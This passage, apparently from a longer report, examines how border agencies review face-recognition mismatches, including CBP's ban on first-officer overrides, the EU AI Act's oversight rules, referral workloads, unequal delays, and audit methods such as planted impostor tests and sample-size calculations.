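The best evidence of the older American procedure is CBP's *1-to-1 Facial Comparison Project Quick Reference Card* (2017), a heavily redacted instruction sheet. The officer took the traveller's picture, reviewed the result on the screen and took another picture if necessary. If the photographs matched, she pressed "Done" and continued the inspection. Otherwise, she could refer the traveller to secondary inspection. The card seems to leave the decision to the officer, although a redacted line may have limited her discretion.

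CBP then tested its own staff between November 2018 and August 2019 by having testers pose as impostors at the border. DHS OIG reports that officers mostly followed the procedures but did not always identify the testers. Its audit doesn't include the number of tests or how many testers got past.

CBP changed the rule before the tests had finished. In a memorandum of 26 April 2019, it told officers to send any traveller aged 14 or over to secondary inspection if both the gallery search and the comparison with the passport photograph failed. Officers there had to inspect the traveller thoroughly and now needed a supervisor's approval before releasing anyone with a mismatch.

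Software later enforced the memorandum by removing the first officer's ability to override a mismatch, making the referral mandatory and alerting a supervisor. In July 2022, DHS OIG described these controls as recent but gave no date. For children under 14, officers could still either override the mismatch or refer the child. The audit doesn't explain the exception. Children probably set off more false alarms, but the Australian experiment suggests that people also find them harder to match.

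#### What the 23,000 referrals show

The audit covers May 2019 to September 2021, so the memorandum had already made referral compulsory when the period began. The auditors found that officers had followed the rule, referring about 23,000 of the 51.1 million travellers. If officers were already complying before the software changed, the change may have had little effect on who went to secondary inspection. It's impossible to tell from the audit, which doesn't separate the months before the change from the months after.

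The rule added little work, since officers referred only about one traveller in 2,200, or 26 a day across the United States. If the face match had failed as often as it did at Australia's SmartGate in December 2011, they would have had to refer about 4.4 million travellers. The American figure is low partly because travellers get two chances to match. An agency whose gates raise far more false alarms would need to do far more work to follow the same rule.

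#### Whether the ban still applies

It is unclear whether officers are still barred from overriding a mismatch. CBP's newer rules, published in the Federal Register (2025), took effect on 26 December 2025, according to MIT's *DHS Announces Final Rule to Implement Biometric Entry/Exit Program*. After a failed match, the rules call for a manual review of the traveller's document. The officer may then carry out further screening or ask for fingerprints, and every inspection booth has a fingerprint reader. The description of this procedure doesn't mention the ban or say that the officer must refer the traveller.

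That could mean CBP has relaxed the rule, or the ban could still be in force and the passage may describe the procedure too loosely to show it. The ban applied only after a failed comparison with the passport. The passage doesn't distinguish this from a failed gallery search, and it covers arrivals and departures together.

CBP officers are not usually stationed at departure gates, so airline staff check the passport of anyone the software fails to match. They may call CBP, whose enforcement teams also get a notification on a mobile device and decide whether to come. An airline employee can be the only person who compares the face with the passport. DHS OIG could not examine how often this happens, because the departure programme kept no data on face mismatches. James Nolan was leaving New Zealand when a reviewer cleared him, so departure checks matter too.

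### What the EU's AI Act requires at a gate

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, contains a two-person rule that might seem to apply to border gates. Article 14 bars organisations from acting on an identification made by certain face-recognition systems until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

The Act's two-person rule covers remote biometric identification, in which a system compares people with a database without their active involvement. The Act excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. A gate that compares one face with one passport photograph does only that, so the Act does not require two people to review its alerts, now or later. The rule is also meant to stop an organisation from acting too quickly on a match, whereas a gate raises an alert when it fails to find one.

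Gates that search a gallery of expected passengers are harder to classify. They identify people, but the traveller knowingly steps up to a camera, so the search is probably not "remote". Even for remote identification at a border, EU or national law can set aside the two-person rule as disproportionate.

The Act's wider duties on human oversight apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that border authorities use to detect, recognise or identify people, except to verify travel documents. A gallery search may well count as high-risk, while a one-to-one check against a passport probably falls under the exception. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias and disregard or override its output.

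An American-style ban would probably be compatible with this, because an officer at secondary inspection can still decide that the machine was wrong. As adopted, the Act gave AI components of the EES until the end of 2030 to comply if they were in service before August 2027.

### The case for removing discretion

As the New Zealand example showed, letting the first officer choose whom to refer gives an impostor two chances to get through. If the first officer misses a share *m*₁ of flagged impostors and the second misses a share *m*₂ of those who reach her, then:

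share cleared when the first officer chooses = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂

share cleared when every alert goes to the second officer = *m*₂

With the same second officer, compulsory referral can't catch fewer impostors, but it sends her many more genuine travellers. The table uses the same invented million travellers as before, with 95 impostors and 9,999 genuine travellers flagged. The first officer has the Sydney passport officers' error rates, and the second clears an invented 10% of the impostors she sees.

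| | First officer chooses | Every alert referred |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers sent to the second officer | 682 | 10,094 |
| Share of them who are impostors | One in 8 | One in 106 |
| Impostors cleared by the first officer | 13 | 0 |
| Impostors cleared by the second officer | 8 | About 10 |
| Total cleared | 21 | About 10 |

Compulsory referral halves the number of impostors who get through by replacing the first officer's judgement with a second officer's. The second officer therefore has to be good at the job. She might have more time, a quieter room or better access to records. If she only glances at the same two pictures, she will make the same mistake the first officer would have made.

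A compulsory rule also protects the first officer from pressure. Tuckett's inspection found that British managers had pressed officers to admit passengers the officers wanted to examine further. Managers would find it harder to press an officer who has no power to clear the traveller. Unlike the remote officer in the Nolan case, she also doesn't have to recognise her own uncertainty.

HSToday's *CBP Stops Imposters at Washington-Dulles International Airport* describes two women who arrived from Brussels on 5 April and presented American passports at separate times. The software reported a mismatch for each of them, and the first officer referred both for a second examination. In separate interviews, they immediately admitted that they had bought the passports. The second examination succeeded through questioning and didn't depend on anyone being good at comparing faces.

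### The case for keeping it

The obvious objection to compulsory referral is the extra work. In the table, the rule sends the second officer about 15 times as many travellers. If each takes 15 minutes, another invented figure, the work rises from about 170 hours per million travellers to about 2,500. At the rate in the American audit, a million travellers would produce only about 450 referrals, or 113 hours. Whether the rule is trivial or unworkable at a given airport therefore depends on how often the machine there raises a false alarm.

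Sending the second officer many more genuine travellers could also make her less careful, because impostors would be a much smaller share of the people she sees. If this low-prevalence effect doubled her miss rate from 10% to 20%, she would clear 19 impostors, barely fewer than the 21 cleared under the discretionary rule. If her miss rate rose above about 23%, compulsory referral would let in more impostors than the discretionary rule does. Nobody has tested this with officers at secondary inspection.

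Delay also matters to travellers. An officer at the first desk can often see why the machine failed, ask the traveller to take off a hat and try again. The Federal Register notice says CBP knows of travellers who have been improperly delayed or suffered other consequences because of a mismatch. The notice refers them to a complaints service, but that doesn't help someone who has already missed a connecting flight.

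Some delays would be hard to avoid under any rule. *The entry/exit system and fundamental rights*, from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, warns border guards that the rate of false results will never be zero, and cites an estimate of about 300 million recorded crossings a year. If every crossing involved a face check and the software matched the best algorithm's performance on NIST's visa and border pictures, about 420,000 genuine travellers would fail each year. With the median developer's software, the figure would be 2.3 million.

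#### Unequal delays

These failures affect some groups more than others. The EU agency asks guards to take particular care with children, people with darker skin and people with facial injuries, because their biometric data may be less reliable. Weiss (2022) pointed out that if the American software was less accurate for some groups, compulsory referral would make their journeys harder and expose them to more scrutiny from law enforcement.

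Suppose, using invented rates, that the machine wrongly flags 100 in every 100,000 genuine travellers from one group and 500 in every 100,000 from another. If a first officer clears 94% of those flagged, as the officers in Sydney did, six people from the first group and 30 from the second go to secondary inspection. Under compulsory referral, all 100 and all 500 go. The second group is five times as likely to be stopped in both cases, but compulsory referral widens the gap between the groups from 24 people to 400.

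This is a serious objection, but it assumes that the first officer treats both groups alike. People tend to be worse at matching faces from groups other than their own, so an officer may correct the machine's errors for some travellers and miss them for others. Discretion also lets an officer be more lenient with people she finds sympathetic. DHS OIG didn't break down the 23,000 referrals by race, sex or nationality, so that figure doesn't show how unequal the American rule was in practice.

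Requiring fingerprints avoids some of this trouble. A genuine traveller who fails the face check but whose fingerprints match can proceed within moments, and the officer doesn't have to judge the face herself. According to the Federal Register notice, fingerprints can be used for most foreigners when a face comparison fails. They are less useful for a country's own citizens if the government has never collected their prints. For those travellers, an agency still has to choose between trusting the first officer and making them wait for a second.

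### Whether the second officer judges independently

A second officer nearly always knows about the alert, because it is why the traveller was sent to her. In Britain, she is supposed to consider it. No published experiment appears to have tested how this knowledge affects officers at secondary inspection, so the likely effects have to be inferred from research on other people.

In Howard and colleagues' experiment, a "different" label barely reduced the share of mismatched pairs that volunteers wrongly accepted. Knowing that the machine found a mismatch may therefore do little to make an officer reject the traveller. An officer who has seen hundreds of false alarms may even be more inclined to accept the traveller, because she assumes that this alert has an innocent cause.

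The first officer's opinion could also influence the second officer, and a compulsory rule makes this less likely. If officers refer only people they doubt, the second officer can infer that her colleague was suspicious, but if they have to refer everyone with a mismatch, she can't tell what the colleague thought unless the colleague passes on an opinion. An agency that wants a fresh judgement could ask the first officer to hand over the passport without comment. But the first officer might have noticed something useful, such as a traveller hesitating over his date of birth. She could write that down for the second officer to read after the second officer has made an initial decision about the face.

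Two officers who judge the same face tend to be fooled by the same impostors, even if they judge it independently. Separate evidence, such as a fingerprint check or an interview, is probably more useful than a second opinion because it can expose an impostor who would fool both officers.

Agencies also have to make sure that the second examination is effective. Biometric Update's *Inspector General finds CBP let migrants enter US with fake ID documents* describes a later American audit of 60 people suspected of using fraudulent documents. CBP admitted three after resolving its concerns and ultimately let another 47 into the country. The auditors chose the cases deliberately, and these were not alerts from a face comparison. Officers also had to consider asylum claims and detention space, so many of the 47 decisions may have been lawful and reasonable. But the audit also found no clear requirement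 for regular refresher training in spotting impostors and false documents, which the next officer must be able to do for a referral rule to work.

### Whether any rule has caught more impostors

No agency appears to have published how many more impostors it caught after changing its rule. The American covert tests came closest, running for about five months before the April 2019 memorandum and about four months after it. CBP may therefore have the data for a rough comparison, but DHS OIG published only the overall finding that officers sometimes missed the testers.

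The 39 impostors whom CBP identified don't show whether compulsory referral helped officers catch them. The audit period began in May 2019, days after referral became compulsory, but the first impostor on the list arrived on 26 September 2020. The other 38 followed within a year. If the memorandum alone had led to these detections, one would expect some in the first 16 months. The software controls might have helped, but the audit doesn't give their start date. CBP was also installing the technology at more airports, and it may have changed how it recorded impostors. Thirteen of the 39 cases were in Atlanta and only five at New York's JFK, a difference that could reflect record-keeping as much as the number of impostors.

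CBP told the auditors that the technology had "dramatically improved" its ability to detect impostors compared with people. This claim is about the software and could be true even if the ban on overrides had no effect. To show that the ban helped, CBP would need evidence that officers at the first inspection used to clear impostors whom the software had flagged, and that officers at secondary inspection now stop them.

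## How an agency can tell whether review works

Evidence of that kind is hard to collect because the record is the same whether an officer clears an impostor or a genuine traveller. It shows an alert, followed by a decision that the faces match. In the invented example of a million travellers, a reviewer with the Sydney officers' error rates clears about 13 impostors and 9,400 genuine travellers. The agency learns about any of the 13 only if something later draws attention to them, as when the police asked New Zealand Customs about James Nolan. The true number of failures may therefore be higher than the number it knows about.

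During the pandemic, some British travellers passed through the gates without taking off their face masks. A Home Office official told Neal's inspectors that everyone in the recorded cases had been the genuine passport holder, and took this as evidence that the software was working. But the recorded cases would not include a masked impostor whom nobody had noticed.

### Following the rule and getting the answer right

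An agency can check whether staff followed the rules much more easily than whether they judged the faces correctly. Suppose an officer must examine every flagged traveller in person. An officer who examines all 10,094 flagged travellers and clears every one has followed the rule, but has let in the 95 impostors among them.

Published audits have mostly measured compliance. The American auditors checked whether officers had referred travellers after a mismatch. Neal's second inspection compared stints, staffing and equipment with Border Force's own procedures. His inspectors watched referrals officers at work but did not test whether the people those officers cleared were the rightful passport holders. They also did not see Border Force monitoring how effective its deployments were overall.

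The Office of the Auditor-General's *Border security* (2017) examined whether frontline staff in New Zealand had the information, tools and resources to process arriving passengers. The auditors held focus groups, sent a questionnaire and observed staff at two airports and two seaports. They concluded that Customs was operating effectively, but they did not set out to measure how accurately officers compared faces. They also left out departing passengers, the group that included both Nolan and the 2016 impostor.

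The same audit mentions a more useful kind of target, one for the result of the checks. New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries, which looks for food and other items that might carry pests, wants 98.5% of international air passengers to comply with its rules by the time they leave the airport. To measure this, the ministry presumably has to find out what passengers are still carrying after the checks. A border agency could do the same for faces by re-examining a random sample of cleared travellers, but impostors are so rare that the sample would have to be enormous.

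### Three false acceptances in 698,000 passengers

New Zealand Customs Service reported in *Five million faces* (2013) that it had audited the face matching in its automated gates in October 2012. Staff manually reviewed three months of arrival and departure data, covering 698,000 passengers, and found three false acceptances. Officers had stopped all three passengers before they left the secure area, and Customs said that none of the cases was a deliberate attempt to get through.

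Three false matches among 698,000 passengers, or about one in 233,000, don't give the gates' false match rate, because nobody knows how many of those passengers were using someone else's passport. If only ten were, the gates falsely matched 30% of them.

We can learn even less about reviewers from the count. The audit assessed the technology, so it doesn't appear to cover impostors whom the machine flagged and an officer then cleared. The officers did well to stop all three passengers, but someone who uses the wrong passport by accident has no reason to hide it. British officers told Neal's inspectors that, similarly, a passenger very occasionally got through on a family member's passport.

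The announcement doesn't explain how the manual review worked. If staff compared every pair of pictures at ten seconds each, they would have needed about 1,900 hours. At the Sydney officers' error rates, they would also have wrongly doubted about 42,000 genuine passengers and missed one impostor in seven. If they started from incidents officers had already reported, they could not have found an impostor everyone had missed. Either way, the count of three is a minimum. New Zealand Customs Service's 2019 announcement gave no newer count and no figure for override errors.

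### What the British records leave out

Under Border Force guidance, staff should log gate faults, unexpected rejections and incidents such as one passenger following another through. For his first inspection, Neal asked for logs from five ports covering more than three years, but the Home Office could not supply a complete set. Some were handwritten, and the digital ones used free text, which inspectors couldn't filter to find patterns. Even Stansted, which kept the best logs, recorded little about how incidents ended.

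The Home Office replied that a central system held accurate records of all faults and incidents. That may well be true of faults such as jammed doors, but better logs would not necessarily help anyone check face decisions, because the guidance doesn't list ordinary face mismatches that an officer clears among the events to log.

The Home Office kept better records of control breaches. It counted 60 from 2018 onwards and noted the cause, the number of passengers and whether staff had recovered them. Most resulted from gate failures. When an officer at the referrals desk clears an impostor, it doesn't count as a breach, because the gate didn't let the impostor through. A false match by the gate can count only if somebody notices it. The records are therefore useful for judging the equipment but not the reviewers.

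By the second inspection, managers had less information than before. Until 2021, ports received a breakdown of referrals that included the number of travellers who failed the face check. After moving to a new computer system, they received a weekly report with the total numbers of passengers and referrals. Managers had no way to analyse the codes that referrals officers use to see why a gate rejected someone. Neal recommended better data on demand, faults, document problems and the reasons for referrals. These data would help managers run the gates, and managers need the number of failed face checks to calculate how often officers override them, but they could not tell from the data whether the officers were right.

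The Home Office also had a target of keeping referrals below 8%. Neal's first report calls the referral rate a good indication of whether the gates are screening passengers properly, because a very low rate might mean that they are failing to reject people. The rate is a doubtful indication when impostors are so rare. Of the million invented travellers, the gate flags 1.01%, and it would still flag 1.00% if it passed every impostor.

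The Home Office also did not give inspectors the error rates of the software then in use. A document about the software's planned replacement gave a false acceptance rate of around 0.01%, which the inspection report describes as one in 100,000 impostor attempts. But 0.01% is one in 10,000, so one of the two figures is wrong. Both figures cover only the software's performance.

### Planted test cases

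An agency can make up for the missing answers by creating test cases whose answers it already knows. Many airports do this in baggage screening. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's real bag. The system records whether the screener finds it and gives feedback. Under EU rules, screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

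At the European airport in the study, screeners found 88% of the planted items. They might do worse with real weapons, because some tests are easy to recognise. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged that about a third had visual flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse where anyone would see it. An agency that planted impostors who looked nothing like their passport photographs would overestimate its reviewers in the same way.

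Planted cases may also improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for a T or an O among similar-looking letters, with each target appearing in only 10% of the ordinary displays. In the last of four experiments, students found 68.7% of the targets in the ordinary displays, and 74.4% when the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a target. False alarms hardly increased.

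Students improved mostly at finding whichever letter the researchers planted more often. In an earlier experiment, students got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the planted displays. Students also improved without feedback on the planted displays, which suggests that they benefited mainly from expecting targets more often. Planted impostors might therefore counter the habit of expecting a match, a habit that feedback alone seems to strengthen.

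The gain might not carry over to faces. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most in the planted displays, but impostors have no common feature to look for. Becker and colleagues cite research on real baggage screening in which detection rose at airports that had adopted planted images, compared with airports that had not. Performance data from these systems are classified, though, so outsiders can't easily check the size of the benefit.

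No published study appears to have examined border officers who regularly receive planted impostors. CBP's covert tests came close, but the published audit gives no miss rate. Remote reviewers would be the easiest to test, because an agency could put two different people's pictures on the screen as if a gate had flagged them. Testing an officer in the hall requires a live tester with a suitable document, which costs more but also tests the officer's questioning. The agency would also have to count wrongly stopped travellers, since a reviewer who rejected everybody would catch every planted impostor.

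### How many tests are enough

A reviewer who catches every planted impostor may be very good, or the agency may have tested her too few times. If she misses a share *p* of impostors, the chance that she catches *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% limit on her miss rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n* when *n* is large

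| Tests without a miss | Upper 95% limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

About 60 tests without a miss are therefore enough to show a miss rate below 5%. Twenty would only just rule out the 14% measured in Sydney. The first row applies to the three passengers whom New Zealand officers stopped. Even if those three had been typical impostors, the officers could have been missing more than half of all impostors.

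Each miss increases the number of tests required. A reviewer who misses one impostor needs 93 tests to show a miss rate below 5%, and one who misses two needs 124. Comparing two rules takes even more tests. If a new rule halved the miss rate from 20% to 10%, an agency would need about 200 tests under each rule to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

Waiting for real impostors would take far longer. If one traveller in 10,000 is an impostor, the agency would have to process about 600,000 travellers to encounter 60 impostors, and it would still have to find out which travellers they were.

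These calculations assume that the tests are as difficult as real cases and that reviewers can't recognise them, and they apply only to the reviewers who took the tests. An agency that gives two tests to each of 30 officers learns how they perform on average, but two tests are far too few to identify a weak officer. If the agency added one planted impostor for every 50 real alerts, each officer would need to review 3,000 real alerts to complete 60 tests. In the invented example, this would also raise the share of impostors among the cases each officer sees from one in 106 to about one in 35, which might make officers more alert.

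### Records that make an override auditable

Planted tests measure how often reviewers miss impostors, but an agency also needs to be able to re-examine a particular decision. For every alert, it could keep these records:

| Record | Use in an audit |
|---|---|
| Both images, as the reviewer saw them | Other people can judge the same pair without knowing her answer |
| Similarity score and threshold | Auditors can start with the clearances that scored lowest |
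| Decision, and who made it | Managers can compare officers, shifts and airports |
| Time taken | Auditors can look for hurried decisions, although a quick one may be correct |
| Later outcome | The agency can learn whether the decision was right |

The override rate alone would be nearly useless, because in the invented million a perfect reviewer would clear 99.1% of the flagged travellers and one who never looked would clear 100%. Checking clearances at random would not help much either, because a random sample of 1,000 from the 9,400 would probably include only one or two impostors. Starting with the lowest scores should find more, as long as the machine tends to score impostors lower than the genuine travellers it flags.

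The later outcome is the hardest record to obtain, because it may depend on a fingerprint check, a police inquiry or a stolen-passport report. Travel records can sometimes supply it. If Nolan's associate later went home on the passport Nolan had used, Customs' records should show its holder leaving twice without arriving in between. A routine search for such sequences could identify some missed impostors without anyone comparing faces again.
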